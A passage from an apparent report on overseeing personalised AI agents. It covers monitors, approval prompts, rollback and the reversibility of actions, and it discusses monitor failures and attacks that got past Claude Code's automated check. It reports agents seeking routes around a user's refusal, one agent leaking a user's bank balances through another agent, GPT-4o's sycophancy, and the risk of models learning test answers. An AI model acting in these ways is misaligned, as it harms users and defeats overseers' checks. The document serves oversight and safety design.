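The main argument against human review is that users rarely know about it. A contractor told 404 Media that most users were probably unaware of the review, and that some had asked ChatGPT to keep a conversation secret. Masking personal details protects users less in agent traces than in chats, because traces are longer. If a filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each identifying detail, it will miss at least one in 18% of conversations with ten details and 64% of traces with fifty.

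A reviewer of personalised agents also needs to see the most revealing information, which is the user's stored memory and permissions. If she sees all of it, she may recognise the user even if the filter has removed every name.

For businesses, Anthropic leaves human review to the customer. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* quotes the principle that "the person doing that review needs to be one of their own". For a consumer agent, that person is the user, who could look at an alert before deciding whether to share that one trace with the company. But shared traces would mostly come from people who had received an alert, so the company could not use them to find what the monitor had missed. To find missed cases, it would also have to ask a random group of users to let a person read some of their unflagged tasks.

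## Intervening when a problem is found

When a monitor, an auditor or a user finds a problem, the company has to decide how much disruption to accept to deal with it. Holding back one email delays a user by a few seconds, but withdrawing an agent from everyone also stops all the tasks that were going well. The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how disruptive they are and how widely they apply.

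| Action | What it needs from the records | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user | The trace, with recipients and amounts | Anything that has already happened |
| Ask for approval | The pending action, the source of its contents and the user's instructions | Earlier actions |
| Narrow a permission | What it allows, who granted it and when | Information that has already gone out |
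| Pause the agent | Running and scheduled tasks, and any other agents involved | Deadlines missed during the pause |
| Restore an earlier configuration or memory | Dated versions of both | Effects outside the agent |
| Undo what the agent did | The state before each action, and any later changes | Disclosures and permanent losses |
| Change the shared model | The model version behind each output | Faults in one user's settings |
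| Withdraw the model from all users | Who used it, and for which tasks | Harm it has already done |

The best choice is usually the easiest action that removes the cause. Changing Matt Robb's "allow always" to "allow one time" would have stopped his agent from sending his address again. Replacing the model would have left the permission in place, and the new model might well have used it the same way.

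Narrowing a permission doesn't help if the agent finds another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user refuses a request. In one account, Shane Mac's finance agent reached Slack through his other agent. The company therefore has to restrict where the information can go, whichever agent or tool handles it.

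Pausing an agent at the wrong moment can cause harm. An agent changing a flight might cancel the old ticket before it buys the new one, and a pause between the two steps would leave the user without a seat. The software should finish or reverse linked steps like these before it pauses.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent's memory removes a bad entry, but also everything the agent has learned since. For the user whose agent forgot why she avoided morning meetings, restoring only the missing condition would be better. Restoring one agent's memory also won't remove a harmful goal that it has already passed to another agent.

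The agent's memory can also stop matching the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a company can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can undo the agent's actions in the world only if they are reversible. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) adds that notes kept through a restoration can become out of date. If the company cancels a mistaken dinner booking but leaves the agent's note about it, the agent may turn down another invitation for that evening.

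### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have with each. The table applies the classes to a personal agent.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Checking the price of a flight | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
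| Compensable | Buying something the shop will take back for a known fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| Hard to recover | Cancelling a booking that only the restaurant can reinstate | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a home address to a stranger | Never act alone |

An action is restorable only if there is a complete record of the earlier state, the person or agent making the repair already has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Mac could delete the Slack post, but his colleagues had already been able to read his balances.

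Annica Benning's agent made another mistake that was easier to repair. Mint reports that the agent booked a dinner in New York for a night when it knew she had other plans. She had it cancel and ask the restaurant to waive a no-show fee of $50 a head. The restaurant agreed, but could have refused. She could not cancel the bikini order and could only hope the shop would accept a return.

Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase legitimate work done after it. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else made a legitimate change, and the researchers then restored the original copy, which erased the later change in all eight cases. Merging the versions instead preserved the later change in the four cases where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, the edits overlapped and the software left the file unchanged, so a person would have had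 to resolve the conflict.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on details that aren't in its name. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab, they recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three. An agent that closes a tab containing a half-written email might therefore do no harm or lose the whole draft.

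Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. These ratings are drafts. When one author reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the drafts for 75 and were more severe for 67.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in a sample of about a million tool calls. This is compatible with the earlier figure, which counts kinds of tool rather than how often agents use them. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, so the share of irreversible actions could be higher for a personal agent that sends messages all day.

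Only a check beforehand can prevent harm from an irreversible action. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on when to intervene, gives a monitor no credit for prevention if it intervenes after the last action it could have blocked. A later alert can still help explain what happened. OpenAI aims for alerts within 15 minutes, which may be soon enough to stop a break-in that takes a day but is too late to stop an email that has already been sent. A company can make time for a check by holding outgoing messages for a few minutes, though this slows replies.

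### When to stop an agent

A monitor is rarely certain that an action is misaligned, so the company needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let p be the probability that the action is misaligned, C the cost of a needless stop and H the harm that a stop would avert. Letting the action go ahead has an expected cost of pH, and stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when

pH > (1 − p)C

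which is the same as

p > C ÷ (C + H)

If C is 2 and H is 200, the threshold is 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer used an equivalent rule to calculate how likely a disease must be before treatment does more good than harm (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, *The threshold model revisited*, 2018).

The rule can justify acting on flags even when most of them are wrong. The monitor in the first worked example raised 90 correct flags and 999 false ones. With C at 2 and H at 200, stopping all 1,089 flagged actions would prevent harm worth 18,000 and lose 1,998 to false alarms. If H were only 20, the stops would prevent harm worth 1,800, which is less than the 1,998 lost. The threshold would then be about 9%, just above the monitor's precision of 8%.

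This calculation assumes that the intervention works. If a stop prevents the harm in only a fraction e of cases, the threshold becomes

p > C ÷ (C + eH)

With the original costs, a stop that works one time in twenty is worthwhile only if the probability p is above 17%.

*RESCUE* (2026) tested this assumption on monitors for robots. In its two main test conditions, no monitor demonstrably cost less than never intervening. When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention raised no alarms on new data. Changing the intervention could improve the result even with the same monitor. A company with personalised agents also has to test the monitor and the intervention together, although stopping a robot in mid-movement is different from holding back an email.

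Thresholds should differ between tasks because the costs do. These values are invented:

| Pending action | C | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming a private file | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Buying a cheap item that the user can return | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| Posting private figures at work | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Buying the last seat on a flight | 100 | 200 | 33% |

They should also differ between users. Djulbegovic and colleagues give a version of the medical rule that includes how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment, so two patients with the same risk can reasonably choose differently. Similarly, H for disclosing an address is much higher for a user who needs to keep hers secret from a former partner than for a shop owner who prints his on every receipt.

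A company that sets one overall limit on false alarms may still treat some users badly. An overall false-positive rate of 1% could mean 10% for one user in twenty and about 0.5% for everyone else. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an overall limit does not protect the worst-affected group, and suggests that a company could set separate limits for different groups of tasks.

How disruptive a stop is also depends on what else needs the user's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modelled several agents that share one person. Each agent can look for missing information in past records, ask the person, or continue with other parts of its task. They proved that ranking each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because answering one question delays the rest. In 864 simulated cases, their method of coordinating the agents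 reduced the modelled cost by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules. They assumed that the person's answers are always correct, which is doubtful for approval prompts.

### How people answer approval prompts

Robb's "allow always" permission let an agent act without new approval, and Benning says her store credit did the same. Whether an agent needs approval should depend on the consequence of its action, such as spending money or disclosing an address, not on which tool or payment method it uses.

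A prompt also has to get the user's attention. Anthropic's study looked at Claude Code, its coding agent, which asks for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

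Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but some of the increase in automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Programmers can usually test code before releasing it, but interrupting a personal agent after it has sent a message achieves little.

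Later evidence about manual approval was less encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

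The testers caught six commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. But Anthropic was arguing for its automated check, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Detecting a dangerous command also did not require knowing what the tester wanted, whereas checking Benning's purchase would have required knowing what she wanted.

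*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A company should therefore be cautious about widening a permission because a user keeps approving requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

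Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who did not work in software and so were closer to the typical owner of a dot. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second saw only the actions that a model referred to them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

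The first group blocked 60% of the unrequested actions, the second 54% and the third, which used standing rules, 40%. The third group's result differed reliably from the first's, but not from the second's after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules did worst mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, everyone who was asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and an action that a user knowingly accepts is not misaligned just because she didn't request it.

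What an approval prompt shows affects how often people approve unsafe requests. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to approve or refuse. In one, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, compared with 32.5% for people who also saw the original instructions and a full log, and 24.2% when the same information was organised around the combined effect of the agent's steps.

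The last improvement could be due to chance, because the estimated effect ranged from 20 fewer unsafe approvals per 100 requests to four more. Decisions also took longer with the fuller prompt, at a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary one. In Mac's case, such a prompt might have read "Nine people will see your bank balances" instead of "Post summary to shared-exec".

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and uses these prompts only for the 0.8% that are irreversible, its user gets eight prompts a day, which take about four minutes to read. The software must also detect when earlier steps make an ordinary action risky. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats sending anything outside as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the user has approved the destination. On recorded runs, their rule would have stopped the relevant action in all 29 attacks they could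 trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that prompted the user before changes but not before reads. Their rule added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra detections depended on treating visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT‑4o update from all its users. The update made the model flatter people and, more seriously, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. GPT‑4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

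OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

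The update went through four kinds of review before release:

- Offline evaluations, a form of static test, generally looked good, including those on behaviour.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests that decided whether to release a model tracked sycophancy.
- Expert testers tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.
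- A/B tests gave the new model to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it.

OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. The user data was weaker evidence than it seemed, because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on a test that measured it. The testers' unease was vague, but it was based on evidence other than user ratings.

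The threshold rule also supports waiting. If a bad release would do 50 times as much harm as a needless delay, a company should hold the update whenever the chance of a serious problem is above about 2%. The testers' comments could easily have justified an estimate that high.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. On Tuesday, about five days after the release began, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished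 for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release reviews. It committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

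The rollback restored the old model but could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had acted on bad advice, 50,000 people would have been affected. Changing the model also leaves in place what it has written to users' memories. In the equation B_t = f(M_t, S_t, C_t), a rollback returns M to its earlier value, but S and C keep whatever has changed since. OpenAI's accounts describe no review of memories saved during those days. The company had seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

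A faulty model in a personalised agent might also send messages, spend money and save new routines before the company withdrew it. The company would need to use the model version in each trace to find the affected tasks, then look for memories and permissions that date from the same period. It would have to review these individually, since a user may have approved some of the changes and come to rely on them. A rollback would not help someone like Robb, whose agent's behaviour came from his own settings.

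### Checking that a correction worked

After a correction, the company should first rerun the failed task with the user's configuration from the time of the failure, changing only what the correction changes. If the failure was intermittent, the company needs to rerun the task many times.

A correction that passes the original test may still fail on other cases. Anthropic addressed this problem when it worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, on the automated check in Claude Code. Apollo shared some attacks that had got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were artificial, so these figures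 do not show how often the check fails in ordinary use.

For Mac's leak, the unseen tests could use different channel names, another kind of private information and a different pair of agents. Some tests should include harmless posts, because an agent that stopped posting in Slack would pass every leak test but be useless to him.

A company that has fixed software shared by many agents can release the fix to a random half of them first. If the failure becomes rarer in that half than in the other, the fix probably caused the difference. If the failure is irreversible, the company should protect the unfixed half in the meantime, for example by asking users to approve each risky action. It then has to compare how often agents in each half attempted the action, because the approval requests would prevent some of the harm in the unfixed half.

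The company can then add the failure to its release tests, replacing the user's names and figures with invented ones. The test has to recreate every condition that contributed to the failure, such as the similar channel names in Mac's case. The company should keep some versions of the test out of training so that a later model can't pass by learning the answers. It should also rerun the test whenever it changes the model, since the correction may not work on the new one.
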